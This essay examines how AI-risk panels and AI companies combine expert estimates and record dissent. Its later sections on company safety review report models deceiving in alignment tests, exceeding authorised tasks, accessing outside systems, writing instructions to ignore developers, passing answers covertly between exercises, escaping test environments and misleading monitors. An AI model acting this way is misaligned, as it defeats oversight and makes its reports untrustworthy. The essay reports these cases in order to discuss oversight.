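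The effect is stronger on small panels. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. The geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 9% if "effectively zero" means one in 10,000, and 1% if it means one in a million. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities is about 50% either way.

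The bigger problem with the mean is exaggeration. Suppose the alarmed member of the first panel privately believes the chance is 5%. If she says so, the panel's mean is 0.35%. If she says 100%, the mean is 5.1%, almost exactly what she believes. The median is 0.1% in both cases.

Anonymity makes this easier, since nobody can ask her to defend the number, although an extreme answer with no reasons would look suspicious. A large panel also limits the effect of one extreme answer. Among the 120 or so experts who rated dangerous capabilities, one person who said 80% instead of 10% would move the mean by about 0.6 points. Among the 34 who rated environmental harm, the same change would move it by two points, about as much as that risk exceeded 10% in the scenario with safeguards.

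### Extra weight for people who do well on tests

A panel can give more weight to experts who have shown good judgment. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a well-known method for this, which he calls the classical model. Experts answer test questions whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate, a low figure that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

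If an expert is well calibrated, the truth on 20 test questions should fall below their low figure about once, between the low figure and the middle estimate about nine times, between the middle estimate and the high figure about nine times, and above the high figure about once. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The expert's weight is that score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges are, and experts with very low scores can get no weight.

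The weights can differ greatly. An expert whose results are 2, 8, 8 and 2 has a calibration score of about 0.62, while one whose results are 5, 5, 5 and 5 has a score of about 0.00014. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets about 4,500 times the weight of the second. If the lone alarmed member had the higher score and the other 19 had the lower one, the panel's estimate would be 19.9%. If the scores were reversed, her answer would barely affect the estimate.

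Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, tested the method by using some test questions to weight the experts and others to check those weights. Weighting by performance beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. The performance-weighted estimates were more precise but somewhat less well calibrated, which is worrying for anyone interested in extreme outcomes.

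The harder problem with AI catastrophes is choosing the test questions. Organisers can ask about benchmark scores or investment, but the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and forecasts of risk by 2100. A test of 20 questions also can't show whether someone's 0.1% forecasts come true once in a thousand times, because that would take thousands of resolved questions.

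Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens gives very little evidence about which estimate is right. Suppose the estimates of 20% and 0.1% both cover the next 75 years, with the risk spread evenly over that period. Ten years without a catastrophe would raise the odds that the 0.1% forecaster is right by only about 3%.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

*A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (2017), by Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy, proposes a method that needs no test questions. Everyone answers the question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

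One of their examples is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes, because it is a large and famous city. The capital is Harrisburg, and those who know this also know that most people will get it wrong. Suppose 65 out of 100 people say yes and expect 90% to agree with them, while 35 say no and expect 75% to say yes. On average, they predict that about 15% will say no. Since 35% actually do, the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular.

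The method produced about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 questions on subjects such as state capitals, skin conditions and artwork prices. It suits a panel in which a minority knows something and understands why the rest don't.

A lone dissenter on a panel of 20 is 5% of the vote. If the panel is judging whether a system is unsafe and members predict, on average, that 2% will say yes, her vote makes "unsafe" win, but if they predict 8%, it loses. The outcome depends on small differences in predictions that people have little practice making, and a member who wants her answer to win can lower the average prediction by saying that nobody will agree with her.

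The method also assumes that people who know more are better at predicting everyone's answers. That is reasonable for state capitals, which some people have looked up, but experts can't look up whether AI will cause a catastrophe and may have different theories about it. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. Under this method, such a mistake would count against their answer by making it look less popular than expected, even if they were right about the danger.

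## How the international scientific panels on AI record disagreement

The International AI Safety Report, the United Nations (UN) panel and the European Union's (EU) scientific panel mostly produce text and votes, not probabilities, so the formulas for averaging estimates don't apply to them. What happens to a minority view depends on who controls the wording, whether members can record their disagreement, and whether all members have seen the same evidence.

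| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sits | Independent writers, with advisers whom governments and international organisations nominate | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed | 60 experts whom the European Commission appointed |
| Who decides the text | The chair | The members, by "broad consensus" | For a formal warning, a majority of members |
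| What a member who disagrees can do | Under the 2024 rules, a nominee could add a note to the report | No published procedure | Vote against |
| Confidential evidence | No power to demand it | No power to demand it | Up to three members can read company documents that the Commission obtains |

### A right to disagree in print

Governments launched the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit in England in November 2023. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the rules for the first edition, which appeared as an interim report in May 2024 and a full report in January 2025.

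Under these rules the chair, Yoshua Bengio, picks the writers and has the final say over the contents and wording. Governments and the UN nominate the members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts. If they can't agree, the chair decides. The members then see a near-final version. Any who still disagree can't block the text, but they can ask for a note of their view in a footnote or an appendix, and the chair must include it.

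The offer is also well timed, because a nominee can read what the chair plans to publish before deciding whether to object. Thiokol's engineers had to object aloud minutes after losing the argument.

The offer to record a dissent covers only the nominees, not the writers or the senior advisers. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) credits 75 experts, of whom only 32 were nominees. The other 43, including the people who knew the evidence best, had no formal way to record a dissent.

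### The one dissent

The interim report has a page headed "Differing views", which lists two objections, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the Irish nominee. He found the general tone excessively negative. The report did note that the future of AI is not predetermined, but he thought its language could suggest that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's influence on policymakers. He also wanted later versions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, democracy and the supply of information, and called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission.

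Seoighe objected to the group's emphasis and coverage, and he thought it sounded too alarmed. He didn't dispute any particular finding or probability. His case shows that a dissenter can be less alarmed than the group, rather than someone whose warnings a complacent group ignores.

The page is a poor measure of how much the contributors disagreed, since they wrote in the same report that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Some nominees may have been satisfied because the text already described both sides of an argument. Others may not have wanted their name and country beside an objection, or may not have had time, since the project took six months.

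It is hard to tell whether the dissent had any effect. In his note at the end of the interim report, Bengio promised more on the environment and on unequal access to AI, but didn't mention human rights assessments. In the introduction to the full report, Bengio and colleagues write that most of the time, in most applications, AI helps people and organisations to be more effective. They may have added this in response to Seoighe or decided on it themselves.

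The full report has no "Differing views" section, although Seoighe was still on the panel and the UK government (2025) confirmed that the writers had followed the agreed rules. The rules also allow dissents in footnotes, so the missing section doesn't prove that every nominee agreed.

The full report does contain a personal statement by its chair, Bengio. After the writing ended on 5 December 2024, OpenAI published early test results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a note saying that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and that readers should consider the new results when reading the risk assessments. Readers can see that this judgment is his and that it came late, which is a good way to handle one person's view. Nominees had no comparable page for a different interpretation of the o3 results.

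### The 2026 edition

The 2024 rules covered only the two versions of the first edition and called for a review before any further reports. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a process in which the nominees give "technical feedback only" and the writers incorporate it where appropriate. The description includes no option to record a dissent, and the report has no section for dissents.

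The United States had a nominee on the panel for the first edition but is not among the countries listed in the second, and the report gives no reason. A government without a nominee has no one on the panel to request a footnote recording its disagreement, so readers who judge the panel's unity only by its dissents could overestimate it when the panel shrinks.

### From three camps to two

Both editions describe disagreement among experts in general, as the 2024 rules required. Their summaries of opinion on loss of control differ slightly:

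| Edition | How it divides expert opinion on loss of control |
| --- | --- |
| January 2025 | Some consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and some see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm could be so severe |
| February 2026 | Some consider it implausible, and others consider it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be so severe |

The 2025 version put experts who expected loss of control in their own category. The 2026 version grouped them with those who thought it fairly unlikely but worth preparing for. The change may have been made only for brevity, but a reader of the 2026 version wouldn't learn that some experts think loss of control will probably happen.

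Neither version gives the number of experts who hold each view. "Some experts consider it implausible" would be true whether one expert in fifty thought so or half of them did. Readers may therefore overestimate the support for a lone sceptic or underestimate the support for a widely held view.

Unlike an average, the prose includes people's reasons for their views. According to the 2026 edition, those who find catastrophic loss of control implausible argue either that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Readers can check each argument against new evidence.

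The text also doesn't identify who holds which view. The senior advisers in 2026 included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI will spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. Both could probably accept a sentence saying that experts disagree. Readers can't tell from the list of advisers what either would have written alone.

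### "Broad consensus" at the United Nations

The UN panel is more independent of governments than its origins might suggest. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the Secretary-General chose 40 candidates from more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The members serve in a personal capacity, elected their own co-chairs, and don't need UN approval for their findings.

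The panels' mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreement. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the contents a "broad consensus" and says that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous".

A disclaimer like this saves members from having to defend sentences they dislike, but readers can't tell from it which sentences those are. Suppose the report contains 100 findings and each of the 40 members privately rejects two. Those 80 objections could be spread so that no finding has more than one opponent, or they could all fall on the same four findings, with half the panel rejecting each. In both cases every member accepts 98% of the report, so "broad consensus" is a fair description.

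The panel reports that experts dispute whether AI-enabled interference explains certain election incidents, and that forecasts of AI's effect on the economy differ by a factor of ten. It also gives seven examples of areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including the effect on jobs and the risk that AI will help people create pandemics. These passages describe disagreement among researchers generally or gaps in the evidence, so they don't show whether the panel's own members were divided.

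Loss of control isn't among the seven examples. In its section on AI agents, the panel states that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as systems gain more agency. Five months earlier, the other report that Bengio led had described expert opinion on loss of control as varying greatly. The two statements are compatible, since a risk that rises from one in a million to one in 100,000 has also grown significantly. But an official who read only the UN's section on agents wouldn't learn that experts disagree about this risk.

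### The critics' case, and what answers it

A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden criticised it for hiding disagreement (*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, 2026). They argue that forty experts from different disciplines and regions are bound to disagree, and that the panel should make this visible. They ask it to publish how it handles minority positions and what counts as a consensus, along with summaries of its meetings. Where there is no consensus, they want it to present the competing views and the basis for each.

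Tucker and colleagues also object that the report emphasises advanced AI and catastrophic risk over the harms of existing systems, and note that this matches the research interests of some prominent members. If they are right, the unrecorded dissenters probably thought catastrophe received too much attention, much as Seoighe thought the tone was too negative. But Tucker and colleagues have no more access to the panel's discussions than other readers. They also paraphrase the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", which goes further than the original, and some members may well endorse everything.

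Tucker and colleagues find it unclear whether governments can filter the panel's conclusions, as they can when they approve the climate panel's summaries line by line. The FAQ, which predates their criticism, had already ruled out UN review or approval. Neither the FAQ nor the General Assembly resolution that founded the panel describes how it settles disagreements among its members, though the resolution sets matters such as the panel's size and its members' terms. The panel can adopt its own procedure, which Tucker and colleagues consider within its remit.

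The short schedule partly excuses the lack of a system for recording dissent. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Agreeing on such a system would have taken time away from the science. The panel will have less of an excuse in its next annual report, which it plans to have ready for a meeting of governments in May 2027.

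Before the UN panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed recording dissenting opinions in notes. Partly to win political support, it also proposed an advisory council that could change the report's language by a two-thirds majority. The UN rejected outside approval of the panel's findings, which protects the scientists from political editing. The UN could still adopt the notes without the council.

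### What the panels can't see

Both bodies synthesise existing research. Neither can compel a company to hand over unpublished tests, but they get company knowledge in other ways. Bengio excluded companies from the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited them to review later drafts. Anthropic and Google DeepMind reviewed both full editions, and OpenAI reviewed the second. A company reviewer who notices a mistake can correct it using facts the writers have never seen, or can say nothing.

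The UN panel includes people with private-sector backgrounds, who may know things they aren't free to share. Tucker and colleagues write that the panel relies heavily on evidence from developers for claims about AI's abilities, while warning that developers often assess their own systems. A dissenter who suspects that a published result is misleading may therefore be unable to show the others why.

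### The EU panel's qualified alert

The EU's scientific panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 experts in June 2026, and they can't work for AI providers. Their most important power is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk.

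Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the support that a worried member needs depends on the action:

| Action | Members who must support it on a panel of 60 |
| --- | --- |
| Start preparing an alert | 1 |
| Request a hearing with outside groups, which the chair may then arrange | 3 |
| Ask the AI Office to obtain documents from a company | 20 |
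| Issue a qualified alert | 31 |

It is sensible to require fewer votes for requesting documents than for issuing an alert. If each member independently had a 40% chance of being convinced by a case, the panel would reach the 20 votes needed to request documents almost 90% of the time, but the 31 needed for an alert only about 4% of the time. A request must still come from the rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, and the AI Office can refuse it.

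The Commission justified the majority rule by the possible consequences of an alert for the company. A single-member rule would be unworkable, because on a panel this large somebody would object to almost every safe model. But a threshold of one-third of the panel, or 20 members, would filter out almost all independent mistakes. If each member wrongly supported an alert about one safe model in ten, independently of the others, at least 20 would do so for fewer than one safe model in a million. Requiring a majority helps mainly with mistakes that members share, for example because they all read the same alarming paper.

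An alert also doesn't force a company to do anything. The AI Office evaluates it within two weeks, may ask for more information, and either takes further steps or closes the case. A false alert takes up some staff time and perhaps hurts the company's reputation, so it could be reasonable to issue one over a fairly small chance of serious harm. The regulation allows this because it sets how many members must agree but not how sure each must be. Thirty-one members who each saw a 5% chance of disaster could issue an alert. Whether they would depends on whether they take their vote to mean "this model is dangerous" or "someone should check".

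### Voting on evidence that most members can't read

The EU panel is the only one of the three with a formal route to confidential company documents, but the regulation lets only the rapporteur and the task's contributors read them. A task normally has two contributors, so at least 28 of the 31 votes needed for an alert that depends on those documents would come from members who haven't read them.

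This limit comes close to creating a hidden profile. The public evidence, which all 60 members can read, may suggest that the model is safe while the documents, which only three can read, suggest otherwise. Those three must then persuade the others without showing them the evidence. They can at least catch one another's mistakes, which Lightle's students couldn't do with unshared facts, but the other 57 members have to decide mainly on trust. The limit protects trade secrets, and companies might resist disclosure even more if all 60 experts had access.

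The voting procedure could matter as much as the threshold. The regulation requires a majority of all members, so in an ordinary vote, not replying has the same effect as voting no. If 20 members don't reply, an alert needs the support of 31 of the other 40. But the regulation also lets the panel adopt a silence procedure, in which members who don't object by a deadline count as agreeing. If the panel used it for alerts and the same 20 members stayed silent, an alert could need only 11 active supporters.

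The regulation has no provision for minority opinions, though the panel could add one to its rules of procedure, which it writes itself and must publish. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, but the regulation doesn't require it to publish vote counts or rejected alerts. The public might therefore never learn that an alert had been proposed and rejected, even if 30 members had voted for it.

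A defeated member also cannot freely make the case in public, because experts must keep confidential what they learn through the panel and the Commission can dismiss those who don't. A member whose concern rests on published research can speak more freely than one who has read the company's files, although the second may have better evidence.

### Printed dissents or a single text

A named dissent limits doubt to a particular finding. Readers of the interim report know that the Irish nominee objected to its tone and to the missing material on rights, so they have no reason to suspect that he rejected the chapter on cyberattacks. The UN panel's general disclaimer casts a little doubt on every finding, so a government that dislikes one can always suggest that members were privately unhappy with it.

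The argument for a single text is that governments find a unanimous panel harder to ignore. Asch's experiments give this some support, since a single dissenter made people much less likely to go along with the majority. Students judging lines are in a very different position from ministers reading a report, but a dissent may well reduce a panel's influence, which does harm when the majority is right.

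A minister who opposes regulation could also use a dissent as an excuse for doing nothing, by quoting one sceptic out of 40 and describing the science as unsettled. Someone who wants strict rules could likewise quote a lone alarmed member. But a single text doesn't prevent this, because a minister could just as easily quote the interim report's conclusion, which acknowledges that experts have no consensus on how likely the worst risks are.

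Another danger is that a government could instruct its nominee to object to an inconvenient finding and so get its policy into a scientific report. The interim report put the country's name in brackets after Seoighe's, although it also stated that its contents didn't represent governments' views. The UN panel's members have promised not to take instructions from governments, so printing dissents is safer there. Either body could also require dissenters to cite evidence.

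The option to dissent probably changes the main text too. A nominee who can threaten to add a dissenting footnote may get the chair to correct a mistake or soften a true statement. Without that option, members who disagree have to find words they can all accept, and the easiest are vague ones like "some experts".

The interim report's executive summary starts on page 9, and its "Differing views" are on page 86, after the conclusion. Many officials will read only the summary and miss the dissent. The 2024 rules also permitted footnotes, which can put an objection next to the sentence it disputes.

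A panel can also keep an unlikely but serious possibility in its main text without naming anyone, as the climate panel did when it included a sea-level rise approaching two metres and labelled it low confidence. This works when the majority agrees that the possibility deserves a mention, but a lone member whom nobody else believes would still need a footnote.

The UN panel could quickly poll its members anonymously on the most disputed findings. A result such as "thirty-three members agree, four disagree and three have no view" would show readers the size of the minority without exposing anyone to pressure from a government or an employer. The poll wouldn't explain why the four disagree, so the panel would still need to invite them to write down their reasons.

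## Safety review and dissent inside AI companies

Reviewers inside AI companies can read confidential evidence that the international panels lack, but they work for the company whose model they are judging. Outsiders rarely learn whether the reviewers agreed with one another. The public knows about them mostly from the companies' written rules and from employees who have spoken up or resigned.

### Who reviews a model and who decides

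OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, but a board committee oversees them and can delay a release over safety concerns. OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024 and chose Zico Kolter, who directs Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, as its chair.

The company's leaders brief the committee on safety tests. If they overruled members of the advisory group who objected to a release, the committee would probably hear about the objection from those same leaders. Aldrich depended on Mulloy in the same way before the Challenger launch.

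The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to document the group's decision and reasoning, but has no rule for recording a minority view. This version dates from April 2025, and OpenAI is replacing it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in August that the original framework, which it mostly wrote in 2023, was obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's reply that the team remains.

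At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report every three to six months, and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires them to send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

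At Anthropic, a colleague's criticism reaches the board in writing, which OpenAI's framework doesn't guarantee, but it arrives after the decision. The exception is when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway. The board and the trust must then approve the report themselves.

Anthropic also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees. If each reader had a 1% chance of noticing and reporting a mistake in it, a committee of ten would catch the mistake about 10% of the time, and 200 readers would catch it about 87% of the time. The extra readers help much less if the mistake concerns a test that only one team ran, because readers outside that team have no way to notice it.

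The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for extra safeguards. Once a model reaches one, an internal governance council must find the written case for its safety adequate before general release. The councils make this decision themselves, while OpenAI's reviewers only advise. DeepMind's framework has no procedure for a council member who disagrees.

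### Asking the staff whether a model has crossed a threshold

Some thresholds are hard to test for. One of Anthropic's used to be whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

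Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document published with the model, describes one of these assessments, a survey of 16 employees. Some first gave answers suggesting that the model might soon be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic asked them what they meant, and none of the 16 held that view in the final count.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos Preview in April. One of 18 employees thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the tools around it. Anthropic wrote that it suspected these numbers would fall if it talked with these employees to clarify their answers, as they had before, but it did not do so this time. It published the answers and still judged the model to be below its threshold.

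Printing the minority's answers is good practice. Asking people what they meant is also sensible, but only if the company asks everyone. Suppose 20 employees answer a yes-or-no question, five say yes and 15 say no, and a fifth of each group has misread it. If the company asks only the five what they meant, one switches to no and the number of yes answers falls to four. If it asks all 20, three people also switch from no to yes, and the number rises to seven.

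A small survey can also miss a minority completely. If a tenth of the staff thought a model had crossed the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them 19% of the time.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

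In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices. Another expert, Andrea Baronchelli, noted that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

The case shows that safety tests can stop a valuable product, but it shows little about dissent, because it isn't publicly known whether the reviewers disagreed or who first raised the problem. The reviewers also had a standard that the model had failed, which made objecting easier than it was for Boisjoly, who couldn't quantify his concern.

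An earlier change at OpenAI may matter more to someone with a vague worry. In August, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test, the company paused its largest planned training run of a certain kind and tightened its monitoring. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, the flagged process stops. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that launching Challenger was dangerous. eWeek put the extra computing at roughly 20% of that used by the monitored work.

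OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* would extend this principle by requiring structured safety documentation before a training run of this kind continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about a system's risks. Its usefulness to dissenters will depend on who writes it, because a team that wants to proceed has little reason to include a colleague's best objection unless the rules require it.

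### What outsiders cannot see

Companies keep their tests and incidents secret, so an outside panel may have one member who knows about them, or none. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the incidents OpenAI disclosed on 16 September 2026. In one, an unreleased model wrote in its own summaries instructions to ignore developers' messages. In another, models used an internal software store as a message board to pass answers between training exercises that were meant to be separate.

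The earliest of the incidents happened in October 2025, but OpenAI didn't disclose it until after Saeri and colleagues had finished their Delphi study and the second *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel's preliminary report had come out. Unless a company contact told them about it, the experts involved had to judge how AI systems behave without this evidence. One model uploading a file to a public website probably wouldn't have changed many estimates, but a full record of such incidents might have, because the experts could have counted them.

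The law doesn't cover every incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes another case involving OpenAI's agents and a German wiki. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but this incident didn't clearly count as either.

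OpenAI has since adopted its own procedure. Any employee can flag suspected misbehaviour by a model, and the safety and alignment teams review it. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, while complex cases take longer. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to disclose an incident can appeal to senior leaders, but the procedure offers no further step if they also decide against disclosure.

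Unreleased models create an even larger gap. An unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. A panel that looks only at the products on sale is therefore judging weaker systems than the ones some employees use every day.

### Warnings that employees signed

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Fortune (2026) linked the letter to reports that two OpenAI models had escaped a closed testing environment. Concern about the pace of development is therefore not limited to lone dissenters at these companies.

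Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that senior people who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private. He left two months before any of his company shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake.

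Two people still at Anthropic backed part of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligent systems, but that he believed it was trying its best. Samuel Marks, another team leader, agreed that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

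These replies support Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believe. They don't establish his claims that executives soften their views in public or that the company is irresponsible, and Hubinger seems to disagree with the second.

David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced his resignation in The Atlantic in early October and called the company's culture broken. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that releasing systems and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted something closer to the care taken at nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch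 reports quits* (2026).

A board that reviews one release at a time has no obvious way to consider Robinson's objection. Suppose the board accepts a 5% chance of a serious failure at each launch. Over 12 launches, the chance of at least one is 46%. A member who objects to the cumulative risk may have no good argument against any single launch.

### What anonymous employees told Axios

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November, Mills (2026) described debates inside the two companies, based on more than two dozen unnamed sources. The sources said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. The sources also described models that hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false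 account of it. Some employees feared that executives would put profits first.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

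Readers can't check how the sources formed their views. Two dozen people could have reached them separately, or could have heard about the same few tests in the same meetings. In the second case their agreement is much weaker evidence, as with any majority that shares its information. The article also can't show how common the view is, since the companies employ thousands of people and those who talk to reporters are probably more worried than average. An anonymous poll of everyone who has used the unreleased models would be better evidence. Either company could run one and publish the answers without revealing technical secrets.

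Some of the sources described a proposal to keep the most advanced models for internal use. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but outsiders would know even less about the systems that worry employees most. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models it has already analysed in public.

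### Leaving or staying

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October, Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to quit. Coxon's appeal to researchers was less sweeping. A Fortune commentary (2026) quotes him asking whether they should put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions".

A warning is more believable from an employee who resigns and gives up valuable shares than from one who complains and stays, because the sacrifice is evidence of sincerity. Resigning also reaches people whom internal channels don't. Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views, and without it Hubinger and Marks might not have stated their own fears so bluntly that week. If a company's leaders have already heard an objection and rejected it, the employee may lose little influence by leaving.

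But a resignation removes someone who might have objected to the next release. Suppose 30% of a company's safety staff think it releases models too quickly. Each year 40% of them leave, compared with 10% of their colleagues, and 30% of all replacements share the worry. The worried share of the staff falls to 13% after five years and eventually settles at about 10%. The chance that a review board of five people picked at random includes a worried member falls from 83% at the start to about 40% once the share settles. The board would be unanimous more often, even though nobody had changed their mind or silenced anyone.

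A departing employee also takes knowledge that successors need time to rebuild. Robinson had written up 12 launches and would have known where earlier reports were weak. Coxon worked on training models, not on reviewing them, so his departure probably took less knowledge away from Anthropic's safety reviews.

OpenAI has sometimes closed teams soon after their leaders resigned. The Next Web reports that the company dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 after both leaders left, and its AGI Readiness team when that team's leader resigned in October. OpenAI might have closed both teams anyway, and their leaders may have left partly because they expected it to.

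Hubinger and Marks took a third course by disagreeing in public while keeping their jobs. They could then take part in the next decision, and outsiders knew where they stood. But both are senior, and a junior employee may not feel as safe doing the same. Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Nobody has shown that the dismissals were a response to dissent, and a company has good reasons to punish leaks. Colleagues who can't tell whether the researchers were dismissed for leaking or for dissenting may still decide to say less.

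Bengio's advice is easier to defend if many people follow it. One departure hardly slows a company, but losing most of its safety staff might, and would be hard to hide. If only a few of the most worried employees leave, the company will probably keep the same plans and have fewer critics on staff.

### Outside testers and published reports

Outside testers can find problems employees have missed or not felt able to raise. The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with strong external testing. But testers usually see only the model a company gives them, for a limited time, so they would learn little about an incident during training.

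Anthropic's risk reports cover more, including safeguards and changes to earlier plans. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. When Anthropic redacts part of a report, it must disclose that it has done so, and it gives a brief reason where it can.

Outside reviewers can read a nearly complete version of the report. Anthropic's policy is to ask them whether they disagree with any of the report's main claims, and why, and the reviewers publish their answers. They can't reveal confidential information, but they are free to criticise the company. Of the three companies' arrangements, this comes closest to guaranteeing that dissent is published.

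Anthropic is required to arrange a review only when a report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version omits information that an outsider would need to judge the risk. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each decide that the public version omits such information. The trust can also request a review in other cases.

The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment. By then the chief executive may already have approved a release, so the public could learn of a disagreement only after the model is in use. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing the review before the board and the trust consider the report.

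### Protection for people who report risks

Both companies have internal channels for complaints. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports that it has broken its safety policy and lets staff choose who receives them. It also gives the board quarterly updates that include reports it found to be unjustified, which is useful because accident investigations lack a record of mistaken warnings. The policy bars Anthropic from using contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

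OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* promises protection from retaliation and advises staff that disagreement alone doesn't mean something has gone wrong. The company promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and to check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing a case. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, notes that OpenAI now treats AI safety concerns as a separate category that could reach the board's committee, but found it unclear whether the experts who review these concerns come from outside the company.

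Channels like these work best for an employee who thinks the company broke a rule. They are less useful to someone who thinks the company followed every rule and still made a dangerous decision. NASA's formal dissent process covers that kind of disagreement.

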